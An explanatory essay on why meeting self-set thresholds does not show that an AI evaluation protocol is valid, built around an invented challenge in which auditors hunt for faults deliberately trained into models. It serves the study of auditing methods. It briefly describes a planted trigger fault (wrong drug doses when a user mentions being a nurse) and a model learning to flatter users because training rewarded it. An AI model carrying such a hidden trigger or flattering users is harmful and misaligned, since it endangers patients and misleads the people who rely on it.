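# External validation of evaluation protocols when their authors set the success criteria

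## What a pilot of an evaluation protocol is, and what validity means

An evaluation protocol is the full procedure for turning an AI system's behaviour into a score or verdict. It consists of the cases, the instructions, the answer key (the verdicts the protocol treats as correct) and the scoring rule. Benchmarks are the most familiar kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for large language models, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, where the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the stored answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A challenge, in which outside teams compete or take part under the organisers' rules, is also an evaluation protocol.

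Researchers who propose a new protocol often begin with a pilot, a small first run before any full study. A pilot is cheap, and it reveals mundane problems that can ruin a large study, such as instructions that two teams read differently. Some developers also want to see how the protocol works for its eventual users. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks, two of whom had tailored or piloted their benchmarks with real clients.

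A pilot's authors need a way to judge its results, so they set a success threshold, the value that a result must reach for the pilot to count as a success. Often nobody else can set it, because the protocol is new and has no earlier results. A self-set threshold is one that designers choose for their own protocol. Authors tend to present it first as a target in the methods section and then as an achievement in the abstract. Readers can then easily mistake passing the threshold for proof that the protocol measures what its authors claim, but a result can reach the threshold for reasons unrelated to that claim.

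Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold does not fit the context or the consequences of misclassifying a system.

### The planted-fault challenge

An example will make this concrete. It is invented: nobody has run this challenge, and its figures come from no study.

Some organisers want to know how well teams of auditors find faults in AI models. They take 20 models and plant a fault in each of ten by training it a little further on examples of bad behaviour. They leave the other ten clean. One of the faulty models might give wrong drug doses whenever the user mentions being a nurse. A model with a planted fault is a planted case, a test case whose right answer the organisers know because they built it in. Their list of faulty and clean models is the answer key.

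Four teams examine five models each, and no two teams share a model. For each model, the team gives a verdict of faulty or clean and writes an explanation. Two scorers then separately judge whether each explanation supports its verdict. The organisers set three thresholds, and the pilot meets all of them.

| What the organisers count | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | at least 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
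| Agreement between the two scorers (Cohen's kappa) | at least 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Teams that finish | at least 3 | 4 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two scorers agree beyond chance. Its formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of cases on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A value of 0.68 could arise, for example, if the first scorer accepts 12 of the 20 explanations, the second accepts 13, and they agree on 17. Then p_o is 0.85, p_e is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.53, and kappa is 0.32 / 0.47, or about 0.68.

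The teams gave 16 correct verdicts. They missed 2 of the 10 faulty models and wrongly reported faults in 2 of the 10 clean ones.

Beyond these counts, the organisers claim that a team's score shows how well it finds faults that arise unplanned in training. For instance, a model might pick up a habit of flattering its users because its training happened to reward flattery. No answer key lists such a fault, because nobody planted it.

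### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated scoring or repeated runs give the same result. According to the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, no examinee is completely consistent, and subjective scoring adds further error. In the planted-fault challenge, the kappa of 0.68 measures only the consistency of repeated scoring. Each model went to one team, once, so the pilot doesn't show whether a second team would have reached the same verdict.

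Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of the scores. This definition follows the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (current English edition 2014), a joint work of the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies. The construct is the property that the designers want to measure, which in the challenge is skill at finding faults.

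A protocol can be reliable but invalid. Suppose a protocol tests the safety of chatbots with 50 requests for dangerous help, and counts a reply as safe if it contains the words "I can't help with that". It will be very reliable. Two scorers will agree on nearly every reply because they only have to look for the phrase, and if the chatbot runs at fixed settings, a second run a week later should give much the same count. But a reply that says "I can't help with that officially" and then gives the recipe counts as safe, while one that talks the user out of the plan without using the phrase does not. The score is therefore close to worthless as a measure of safety, and more agreement between the scorers would not improve it.

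Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, has terms for both problems with this score. The score depends partly on the habit of using one phrase, which is extraneous to safety, and this produces construct-irrelevant variance. It also leaves out most of what safety consists of, which is construct underrepresentation. Messick describes the irrelevant variance as reliable. An extraneous influence that works the same way every time makes scores more consistent but less accurate as measures of the construct.

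Real measurements have had this problem too. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, re-examined 1934 data in which Kelley and Krey had measured traits of schoolchildren both by ratings from fellow pupils and by a word-association test. The pupils' ratings of courtesy had a reliability of 0.82, but they correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy on the association test, and at 0.74 with the pupils' ratings of honesty. The 0.13 proves little on its own, since the association test was itself unreliable (0.28 for courtesy). The 0.74 is stronger evidence of a problem because it is almost as high as the reliability of the courtesy ratings. Courteous children may well be more honest, but it would be odd for the two traits to be so closely related. More likely the pupils were rating a general impression of each child. Campbell and Fiske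 saw strong effects of method in these data and "almost total invalidity".

They define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, while validity shows in agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. They treat the two as regions on one continuum. The challenge's kappa sits far towards the reliability end, since both scorers read the same explanations and applied the same rule.

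Reliability still matters. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues called it a "necessary but not sufficient condition for validity", which is the usual view. If two scorers cannot agree on whether an explanation supports its verdict, it is hard to see what the resulting score could mean. However, pursuing agreement can also do harm. Benchmark authors often set a minimum level of agreement and drop the borderline items that fall below it. The remaining items show better agreement, but they may no longer cover the situations in which safety is hard to judge. Another developer in the same interviews thought a good safety benchmark should capture such differences of opinion, because people in different parts of the world have different stereotypes in mind.

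### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In at least this sense, they thought it naive to ask whether a test is valid, as one might ask of the planted-fault challenge.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict palm sweating, because prediction doesn't require interpreting the scores. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs other evidence, because the same correlation could appear if X measured academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an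 existing anxiety scale, as one would expect if it measured anxiety. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which counts against ambition. The test stays the same throughout, so the new evidence bears only on how to interpret its scores.

Messick still held this view forty years later. For him, validity is a property of what the scores mean, and researchers have to keep asking whether that meaning holds for other people or in other settings. The American Educational Research Association and its partners reject the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test". Kane (2013) names the two objects of validation, interpretations and uses, in the title *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*.

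Salaudeen and colleagues share this view but cite Borsboom and colleagues (2004) as an exception. One criticism is that the standard definition conflates what a score means with what people may do with it. This has some merit, since a score can mean exactly what its authors say and still be a poor basis for a decision. But it makes little difference to the planted-fault challenge, where the meaning of the score is already in doubt.

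The point matters in AI because one score often has to support many claims. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook is a modest step. Concluding that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning is a much larger one, because human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability, and the problems provide little evidence about either. The first claim is about accuracy on a given set of questions, which can be measured directly, while the second is about a construct, which researchers can only approach through indicators. The wider the gap between what someone measured and what they claim, the more evidence the claim needs. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a version of the framework for policymakers,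 reduces it to three questions: what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

The 16 correct verdicts in the planted-fault challenge allow for several claims in the same way:

1. These four teams gave the right verdict on 16 of these 20 models. This is just the count, and it needs nothing beyond a correct answer key.
2. The same teams would do about as well on another 20 models with faults planted by the same recipe. This needs some reason to think that the first 20 were typical, and that the teams' performance is stable.
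3. A team's score shows how well it finds faults that arise unplanned in training. This is the organisers' claim, and it needs evidence about faults of that other kind.

Some of the difficulty arises before anyone collects data. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate four levels: the background concept (the loose everyday idea), the systematized concept (an explicit definition of it), the measurement instrument, and the measurements of single instances. They argue that machine learning researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. The organisers of the challenge would be doing this if they went straight from "skill at finding faults" to a set of 20 models without deciding, for example, whether a team has found a fault if it rightly calls a model faulty but describes the wrong problem. According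 to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity has had limited attention in AI evaluation practice, so such gaps are unsurprising.

### Two senses of "external"

"External" validation can mean validation with data from elsewhere or validation by people other than the authors. The first sense is the one in "external validity", which Salaudeen and colleagues define as the extent to which an evaluation generalises across environments or settings. Li and colleagues use both senses. They discuss threats to the external validity of benchmarks, such as changes in the harmful content that circulates online, and complain that companies' internal safety evaluations rarely face external scrutiny.

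Either can occur without the other. Suppose the organisers of the planted-fault challenge borrow 20 new models from a laboratory abroad, plant faults in ten of them and run everything again. The data now come from elsewhere, but the same people still choose the faults, set the pass mark and decide whether the result counts as a success. Or suppose they give the original 20 models and the answer key to a university group, which repeats the scoring. The outsiders have then checked only how the protocol performs on the organisers' own cases.

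Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to successful predictions about very different sorts of behaviour than to successful predictions about similar ones. They also considered a claim unsubstantiated unless the evidence for it is public, so that other scientists can criticise it and offer other interpretations. They expected test authors to take fair account of other researchers' evidence.

Independent validation requires more than the second sense of "external" alone. It is a test of the protocol in which people with no stake in it control the cases, the thresholds and the verdict. They will usually also want an outside criterion, meaning a measure of the construct or its consequences that does not come from the protocol. For the planted-fault challenge, this might be a record of how often each team had found unplanted faults in models already in public use.

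## Why meeting one's own threshold does not show validity

The planted-fault challenge met all three of its thresholds. This supports the organisers' claim only to the extent that the same result would have been less likely if the claim were false. If nearly all protocols would pass, whether valid or invalid, a pass is weak evidence of validity.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule makes this precise. For the calculation, treat validity as a yes-or-no matter, and let V mean that the scores support the interpretation their authors give them. Then:

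P(V | pass) = P(pass | V) × P(V) / [P(pass | V) × P(V) + P(pass | not V) × P(not V)]

Suppose a reader initially gives a protocol a 0.5 probability of being valid. The authors have chosen an easy threshold, which a valid protocol would meet with probability 0.95 and an invalid one with probability 0.80. A pass raises the probability of validity only slightly, to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.400), or 0.54. Now suppose they had chosen a harder threshold, which a valid protocol would meet with probability 0.80 and an invalid one with probability 0.10. A pass would then raise the probability of validity to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 0.89. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from a study.

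Passing the harder test is more convincing evidence of validity, even though a valid protocol is less likely to pass it. The strength of the evidence depends on the Bayes factor, which is the chance that a valid protocol passes divided by the chance that an invalid one does. Multiplying the prior odds of validity by this factor gives the updated odds. The factor is about 1.2 for the easy test and 8 for the hard one, so a sceptic who initially gave the protocol a 0.20 probability of being valid would raise it to 0.23 if it passed the easy test, or to 0.67 if it passed the hard one.

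Failing the easy test would lower the undecided reader's probability that the protocol is valid from 0.5 to 0.2, so an easy threshold is a reasonable way to catch a badly flawed protocol. But to interpret a pass, a reader needs to know how often an invalid protocol would also pass, and a pilot report that gives only the threshold and the result doesn't include this.

### Thresholds that are easy to meet

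Whether a threshold is low depends partly on what a trivial method would score. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for auditing AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. One task is to find capabilities that an agent has but doesn't need. Methods are scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged capabilities that are excess with the share of excess capabilities that the method finds. Flagging everything scores 0.601, while a scanner that combines five rules scores 0.654. A method that does no auditing would therefore have met a pass mark of 0.60. Zhao and colleagues report the trivial score next to the others, so readers can see how little the scanner improves on it.

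A threshold can also be easy to meet because it covers only one kind of error. For example, a reviewer can catch most bugs by rejecting most of the code it reads. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to judge whether pieces of chip-design code were correct, using matched pairs of buggy and correct code. Eleven models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so all eleven would have met a requirement to catch 95%. One of them, GPT-4.1, missed only 1.8% of the bugs but also rejected 58.8% of the correct code.

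Sometimes the procedure practically guarantees a pass. Before the human evaluation in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), three annotators practised on 50 dialogues until they reached a kappa of 0.75. This is a sensible way to train annotators, but 0.75 is only the point at which training stopped. In the formal evaluation, their agreement was 0.61. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026), which presents a method for developing software with AI, describes a program containing a check whose condition could never become false. All 62 tests passed anyway, and the flaw was found only through mutation testing, which breaks code on purpose to see whether the tests fail.

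In the planted-fault challenge, nearly any protocol would get three cooperative teams to finish. The threshold of 14 correct verdicts out of 20 is more demanding. A team that called every model faulty would get exactly 10 right, and a team that tossed a coin for each model would reach 14 or more only about 6% of the time. But the threshold may still be low for teams that are good at something other than finding faults.

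### A mistake shared by the cases and the answer key

When the same people build the cases, the answer key and the scoring rule, one mistaken assumption can affect all three. The results then look fine because the three parts are consistent with each other.

Zhao and colleagues found that in one of their six sources of agent configurations, the capability a task needed always came first in the list. A rule based only on this order, and not on names or permissions, found all 510 excess capabilities in that source with no false alarms. A perfect score on that source therefore reflects how the source was put together, and a method could achieve it without using any information about permissions. They also point out a circularity in using language models to write answer keys. For some of their sources, a capability counts as excess only if two models both label it that way, so each of those models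 finds every excess capability by construction.

An answer key can also be wrong. Mahmud found that in six of 120 pairs of modules, the "buggy" module worked as well as the correct one and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed. This mistake made the models look worse, but a faulty key can also make them look better.

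In the challenge, only the faulty models get extra training. If this also changes their writing style slightly, teams could pick out the ten retrained models by style without finding a single fault, and every pick would count as correct. The organisers could address this by training the clean models further on harmless text, but they would still be assuming that a fault planted by their method is about as hard to find as one that arises unintentionally.

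The evidence on whether planted bugs can stand in for real ones is mixed. Mahmud compared planted bugs with real errors made by code-writing models, using the same 42 designs for both. The 12 reviewer models together missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the planted bug in 9 of 504, so testing with planted bugs made their miss rate look about a third as high. The rate at which they rejected correct code hardly changed.

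Other results are more favourable to planted faults. *DataTrace* (2026) compares planted and natural faults in data pipelines and finds no overlap in fault types, yet the ranking of the systems by ability carried over from one set to the other. The comparison used only ten natural incidents and three models. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which plants bugs in ordinary software, reports no evidence that experts could reliably tell its bugs from natural ones. Its main pattern also reappeared on a benchmark built by others. Perhaps rankings carry over from planted to natural faults better than error rates do. If so, organisers who only want to rank teams have less to worry about than those who want to say how many faults a team will miss.

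### Criteria that measure something else

Completion and agreement are popular criteria because they are easy to count. In the challenge, all four teams finished and the two scorers mostly agreed. Both results would be just as likely if the planted faults had nothing to do with real ones, so their Bayes factors are close to 1. The pilot met three thresholds, but only one result, the count of correct verdicts, was relevant to the organisers' claim.

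Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, show that an instrument can meet its consistency criterion while scoring responses wrongly. Their instrument uses one language model to rate AI responses on nine dimensions, with six questions each. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, must be at least 0.70. In an early version, the tool-use dimension passed with 0.758, although responses were losing marks for not using tools that the experimenters had withheld. Presumably the same mistake affected several of the questions, which would have made their answers agree more closely.

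Doleh and colleagues noticed the problem themselves and revised the dimension even though it had passed. In the latest version, all nine dimensions meet the threshold, and the team describes the instrument as largely validated. But their main empirical evidence is alpha and factor analysis, which checks whether the questions group together as intended. Both methods measure only how the ratings relate to one another, and the team's experience with tool use is a good reason to doubt that this is enough to show validity.

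Agreement between repeated runs has the same weakness. Mahmud took the majority of five answers from each of three models. All five answers were identical for 93 to 94% of the items, and accuracy did not improve, because the models made the same errors each time. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), indicators can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement supports validity only if there is a substantive account of why they measure the intended property.

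Some authors limit what they claim a technical check can establish. Luo (2026), in *XScientist*, proposes a protocol for recording automated research and does not treat a passed integrity check as evidence of scientific truth. In *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026), a new rule for citing evidence in AI audits of websites worked on prepared examples, but the paper likewise does not take this to mean that the evidence a model cites is relevant.

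Even the count of correct verdicts may measure something slightly different from skill. Mahmud had other models judge the explanations behind 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, with a human check. Overall, 94% of the explanations identified the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B, which called 74% of the buggy modules buggy, gave the right reason for only 41% of them. The challenge could hide the same problem, since a team that argues convincingly for the wrong fault in a faulty model still gets full credit.

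### Criteria chosen after the data

Suppose researchers running a pilot record five outcomes and do not say in advance which one will decide success. Each outcome has a 25% chance of reaching its threshold by luck, independently of the others. The chance that all five miss is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%. If the researchers then report a successful outcome as the criterion, readers will think the chance of a false pass was 25%, when it was about 76%. The chance would be lower if the outcomes tended to pass or fail together, and 25% if they always did.

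The challenge organisers could change the threshold to suit the results without making a false statement. If the teams had caught 9 of the 10 faulty models but wrongly reported faults in 7 of the 10 clean ones, they would have given 12 correct verdicts and missed the threshold of 14. The organisers could then decide that the real purpose was to catch faults, set the threshold at 80% of faulty models, and report a result of 90%.

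The philosopher Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, includes the way someone specifies a test criterion among the "biasing selection effects" that can spoil a test. Rubin (2025) explains that cherry-picking and selective reporting make a procedure more likely to pass a hypothesis in error. This can happen without bad intentions, because researchers make many small decisions between collecting data and drawing a conclusion, and each can seem reasonable while leading towards the result they hoped for.

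*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) reports all 108 evaluations from an experiment that applied 27 preregistered criteria in each of four parts. Only 19 evaluations passed, but every part had at least three passes, so someone choosing criteria afterwards could have presented any part as a success by reporting only those. Eight of the 19 passes came from two calibration criteria that were met in all four parts.

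Zhao and colleagues had a similar result with a threshold of 0.70 for early warning of agent failures. They fixed their comparisons for one collection of runs before scoring, and no method's estimate reached 0.70. For a second collection, they assembled the comparisons after looking at scores, and some estimates reached it. The second collection may simply be easier, and they label those comparisons exploratory. Reporting only the second collection would have made the result look like a success.

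Late choices do less harm if the authors then collect new data. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) reports two decisions made after inspecting a pilot of 316 runs, gives their dates, and re-estimates every confirmatory figure on data collected afterwards. Preregistration is meant to prevent late choices altogether, but it does nothing about a criterion that is too easy to meet. Moreira preregistered that any one of 19 ways of criticising a software design would count as redundant only if the others found every defect it found. None was redundant, but Moreira calls this verdict weak because almost nothing could have met the condition for removal.

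### Bias and circularity

People often object that self-set thresholds invite bias. Authors want their protocol to succeed, and this may affect where they put the threshold, how they settle a borderline verdict or which result they report. Circularity is a different problem, in which a test relies on the assumption it is supposed to check.

An honest, unbiased author can still have a circular test. Suppose the organisers of the challenge fix every threshold in advance, publish all their data and would be just as happy to report a failure. They still plant the faults by their own method and score the teams against their own list. If planted faults differ from unplanned ones in some way that matters, nothing in their data will reveal it. Mayo notes that the method has to be capable of finding flaws, however sincerely someone has tried to find them.

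Bias and circularity also need different remedies. An outside statistician who controls the analysis can reduce bias, but the circularity remains if that statistician uses the organisers' models and answer key. Even perfect agreement between authors and outsiders would not be reassuring if they had all used the same cases. Conversely, authors might avoid circularity by comparing their scores with a good outside criterion, but introduce bias by leaving out the comparisons that went badly.

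Honesty helps to expose circularity. Zhao and colleagues found the flaw in their list order because they had recorded where each case came from and tried a rule that used only a case's position in the list. But authors can only look for shortcuts they think of, and some questions need data they do not have. Moreira acknowledges that the method's proponents also evaluated it and that they ran no project without it. Moreira concludes that the experience so far shows the method can be applied, but leaves open whether it works better than the alternative.

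### The reply from severe testing

Defenders of self-set thresholds can answer that it does not matter who sets a threshold, as long as the protocol could easily have failed to meet it. An outsider's threshold can be easier to meet than an author's. This reply fits Mayo's account of evidence, which sets no condition on who designed the test. In that account, a hypothesis has passed a severe test if the data agree with it and, with high probability, would have agreed less well if it were false.

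Authors sometimes fail their own tests. Zhao and colleagues set five requirements for the faults they planted in records of agent runs. One was that nobody could detect a fault just from traces left by planting it. Their first set of faults failed this requirement outright. They built a second set to avoid the problem, but could not establish whether it met three of the five requirements, and they did not count either set as evidence. Moreira predicted which two of the 19 ways of criticising a design would overlap most, but those two had no defects in common. Moreira gives this failed prediction more weight than the confirmations, which seems right because it shows that the experiment could produce an unwelcome result.

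This reply also gives the planted-fault challenge some support. Teams deciding by coin toss would have got 16 or more verdicts right only about 0.6% of the time. So the claim that the teams can tell these faulty models from these clean ones better than chance has passed a severe test, even though the organisers set the threshold themselves.

But the organisers claim more than that, and severity doesn't carry over from one claim to another. Mayo argues in *Response to Ben Recht's post* (2024) that a statistically significant result severely tests only the claim that the null hypothesis is false, and that the test's error rates do not apply to a broader research claim. In *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2019), Mayo describes a dispute over whether people who feel clean judge immoral acts less harshly. Experimenters had tried to induce the feeling partly by having subjects unscramble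 words related to soap. Repeating the experiment can show whether the effect on judgments is real, but not whether unscrambling such words makes anyone feel clean. Mayo says psychologists need to test the measurements themselves.

A second calculation applies this to the challenge. Suppose the teams are either using a general skill at finding faults, only recognising traces of the organisers' recipe, or guessing. Assume that either of the first two abilities would give the right verdict on 80% of these models. The starting probabilities are again invented.

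| Explanation | Probability before the pilot | Chance of at least 14 correct | Probability after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill at finding faults | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Recognising the recipe | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The probability of general skill rises from 0.50 to 0.65 only because the pass almost rules out guessing. General skill is still twice as likely as recognising the recipe, as it was before the pilot. Raising the threshold, even to 20 correct verdicts out of 20, would not change that ratio, because both explanations predict every possible score equally well.

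Mayo criticises Bayes factors partly because a hypothesis can do far better than one rival and still be poorly tested. The table illustrates this. If the organisers compared general skill only with guessing, they would get an impressive Bayes factor of about 16 in favour of skill, but the comparison would leave out the recipe. Mayo also objects that a Bayes factor computed from the data alone stays the same whether the authors chose their hypothesis before or after seeing the data. The calculation can meet both objections here, but only if it includes every serious rival and takes account of how the authors chose their criterion when working out the chance of a pass.

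Artificial experiments can still support conclusions about the world outside. Mayo cites as an example Harlow's work with monkeys, which preferred a soft artificial mother to a wire one that supplied food. But such experiments need testable implications. For the challenge, researchers would need to look for a result that general skill would probably produce and recognising the recipe would not, such as teams finding faults that nobody had planted.

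## How results change when authors test their own work

Researchers in several fields have compared the results authors get when they test their own work with those others get when they test it. The authors' results are usually better, sometimes by a lot, though bias is only one possible reason.

### New methods in computational research

Journals in computational biology often require authors who propose a new method to compare it with existing ones. Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self-assessment trap*, object that this makes authors "judge, jury and executioner". They surveyed 57 papers in which authors assessed their own methods, and found none that presented the method as good but not the best. Norel and colleagues attribute many such results to selective reporting. Most papers that claimed the best performance used only one or two performance measures. When authors used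 more than two, most methods came second or lower on at least one.

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) examined 55 papers on supervised classification methods. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and all 43 described it as better than or comparable to its competitors, though only about a third claimed that it was better in general. The other 12 papers compared existing methods, and five of those named no clear winner.

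Neither survey shows that the authors were wrong. Researchers presumably abandon many methods that work badly before writing them up, so the published ones should be better than average. A fairer test is to have other researchers compare the same two methods and see whether the newer one still wins.

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, studied methods that clean up raw data from a chip used to study chemical marks on DNA. When a paper introduces method B and compares it with an older method, A, its authors would like B to win. If a later paper introduces method C and compares it with both, its authors have no obvious stake in whether A or B does better, so Buchka and colleagues treat that comparison of A with B as neutral. They collected pairs of methods that had been through both kinds of comparison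 and counted how often the newer method won in each, with a tie as half a win.

| What they counted | Newer method wins in the paper introducing it | Newer method wins in neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Overall result of each paper | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate analyses within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

Newer methods won more than half of the neutral comparisons, which suggests real progress, since they would have won about half if they were no better than older ones. But a win reported by a method's own authors is weak evidence that the method is better, because nearly every new method wins when its authors run the comparison.

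These figures are rough. The person who extracted the data knew which papers were neutral and expected the new methods to do worse in them. Some of the published graphs were ambiguous, so that expectation could have affected the count. The comparisons also overlap too much for ordinary confidence intervals. Buchka and colleagues present the study as an illustration, but a few misread graphs are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 percentage points.

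New methods can look better in their authors' own tests without any dishonesty. When a new method gives a surprisingly bad result, its authors look for a bug, but they are likely to accept a similar result from a competing method. They may also try several versions of their method and report the one that did best on their data. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) adds that authors may, consciously or not, adjust both the method and the study design until the method performs well. Sauer extended an existing benchmark study and found that its results varied with choices such as how to treat missing performance values and how to turn scores into a ranking. A researcher could easily exploit this to get a favourable result.

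The organisers of the planted-fault challenge could make the first of these mistakes even in a careful pilot. They would probably have checked the answer key for errors if the teams had given only 12 correct verdicts, but they had less reason to check it when the teams gave 16.

### New programmes in education

Trials of educational programmes usually report an effect size, which is a finer measure than wins and losses. It is the difference in average score between pupils who received the programme and pupils who did not, divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores. An effect of 0.20 SD means the programme raised the average score by a fifth of a standard deviation.

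*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compares evaluations that a programme's developers ran or paid for with independent evaluations. The data came from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research. Within the same programme, the developers' evaluations found effects 1.7 times as large on average. Developers having better programmes to test can't explain this difference, because both kinds of evaluation covered the same programme.

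Wolf and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, but they found some evidence that developers are more likely to leave disappointing results unpublished. A government or foundation that funds an independent evaluation will expect a report whatever the outcome, while a developer can decide not to release one. The average published result could then be too high even if every published study were accurate.

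*How methodological features affect effect sizes in education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) reviewed 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes and found effects roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. Effects were also about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished reports, so who wrote the test is only one of several influences, and these may occur together.

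Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) classified each test by whether the people who made it might have a stake in the programme, and controlled for study quality and programme features. Tests made by people with a possible stake still showed larger effects. Neither study quality nor how faithfully schools had carried out the programme seemed to explain this. The gap also appeared within single studies, at 0.24 to 0.32 SD. That is large for education, where a whole programme may have an effect of 0.10 SD on an independent test.

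### Evidence from individual test questions

An average effect doesn't show which questions pupils improved on. Suppose two tests of ten questions each show an average improvement of 0.3 SD. On the first, pupils improved by 0.3 on every question, while on the second they improved by 1.0 on three questions and not at all on the other seven. The standard deviation of the effects on individual questions is 0 for the first test and about 0.46 for the second. One would expect the first pattern if the programme had improved the underlying skill. The second suggests that it improved something specific to those three questions, which might not help on another test of the same skill.

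Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, used pupils' answers from 32 randomised trials to compare effects on tests that researchers had developed for the study with effects on independent tests. The trials supplied 35 effect sizes from the researchers' tests and 19 from independent ones. The average effect was 0.10 SD on the independent tests and 0.14 SD higher on the researchers' own (95% credible interval for the gap, 0.08 to 0.22), which makes it more than twice as large.

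The effects on individual questions also varied more on the researchers' tests, with an average spread of 0.20 SD compared with 0.10 SD on the independent ones. Tests with a larger spread tended to show larger average effects. When Gilbert and Soland accounted for this spread, the gap in average effect between the two kinds of test fell from 0.14 to 0.12 SD.

Gilbert and Soland considered two explanations for a link between spread and effect size. An independent test might match the programme badly, so that pupils improved on the few relevant questions and not on the rest. A large spread should then go with a small average effect. Alternatively, researchers might choose questions that they expect the programme to affect, but guess wrong about some of them. This would produce a large spread and a large average effect, which is closer to what Gilbert and Soland found.

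One vocabulary test in their sample had an average effect of about 0.5 SD, but the effect on one word, "settle", was more than 3 SD. The programme reportedly did not teach that word directly. Uneven effects therefore don't establish why pupils improved more on some words than on others, even when drilling seems the natural explanation.

The spread accounts for only about 15% of the gap. The researchers' tests were also less internally consistent (an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.75, against 0.87), but this did not explain the gap, nor did the number of questions or the range of their difficulty. Most of the gap is therefore still unexplained, perhaps partly because the spread only reflects uneven alignment between a test and a programme. If researchers wrote every question equally close to their lessons, pupils might improve by the same amount on each, making the spread zero even if little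 of the improvement carried over to other tests.

Even the 15% is uncertain. The adjusted gap of 0.12 SD has a credible interval of 0.05 to 0.19, which overlaps heavily with the interval for the original gap. When Gilbert and Soland also adjusted for school subject, the gap was 0.08 SD with a standard error of 0.05, which is not clearly different from zero. They think their main results survive this check, but they call the work exploratory. Few of their trials included both kinds of test, so they were mostly comparing different studies. The within-study gap that Wolf and Harbatkin found is better evidence that it matters who wrote the test. Gilbert and Soland offer a plausible explanation for a small part of this effect.

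Their advice would also suit a benchmark. They recommend that researchers write questions that cover the whole skill and check whether a few highly sensitive questions produce most of the effect. In one trial they cite, removing a single question reduced the effect by 40%.

### Risk assessments and clinical predictions

Assessment tools resemble evaluation protocols more closely than school programmes do, because they also turn observations into a score. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) reviewed studies of tools for predicting whether someone will be violent, comparing those by the tools' designers with independent ones. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article about one such tool, they found predictive validity was twice as high when the designers were among the authors. The measure was presumably a ratio such as an odds ratio,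 since a tool that is right more than half the time cannot double its share of correct predictions.

Even agreement between scorers can depend on who runs the study. The same article describes two studies of whether different assessors give the same person similar FOTRES ratings. Agreement was excellent in a pilot that was not independent, but low or medium in a small independent study. Two studies of one tool don't establish a pattern, but they are a reason to be careful with the challenge's kappa of 0.68, because the organisers' own scorers may share an understanding of the scoring rule that is missing from its written version.

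Some reviewers now set aside studies that developers conduct on their own tools. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, a systematic review, leaves them out of its main analysis. Of the 36 studies it found, 27 were independent, and two of the tools had been validated only by their developers. Another review, *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, notes that developers often take part in early validation because they know the tool best. Its authors do not imply misconduct, but they still want independent replications.

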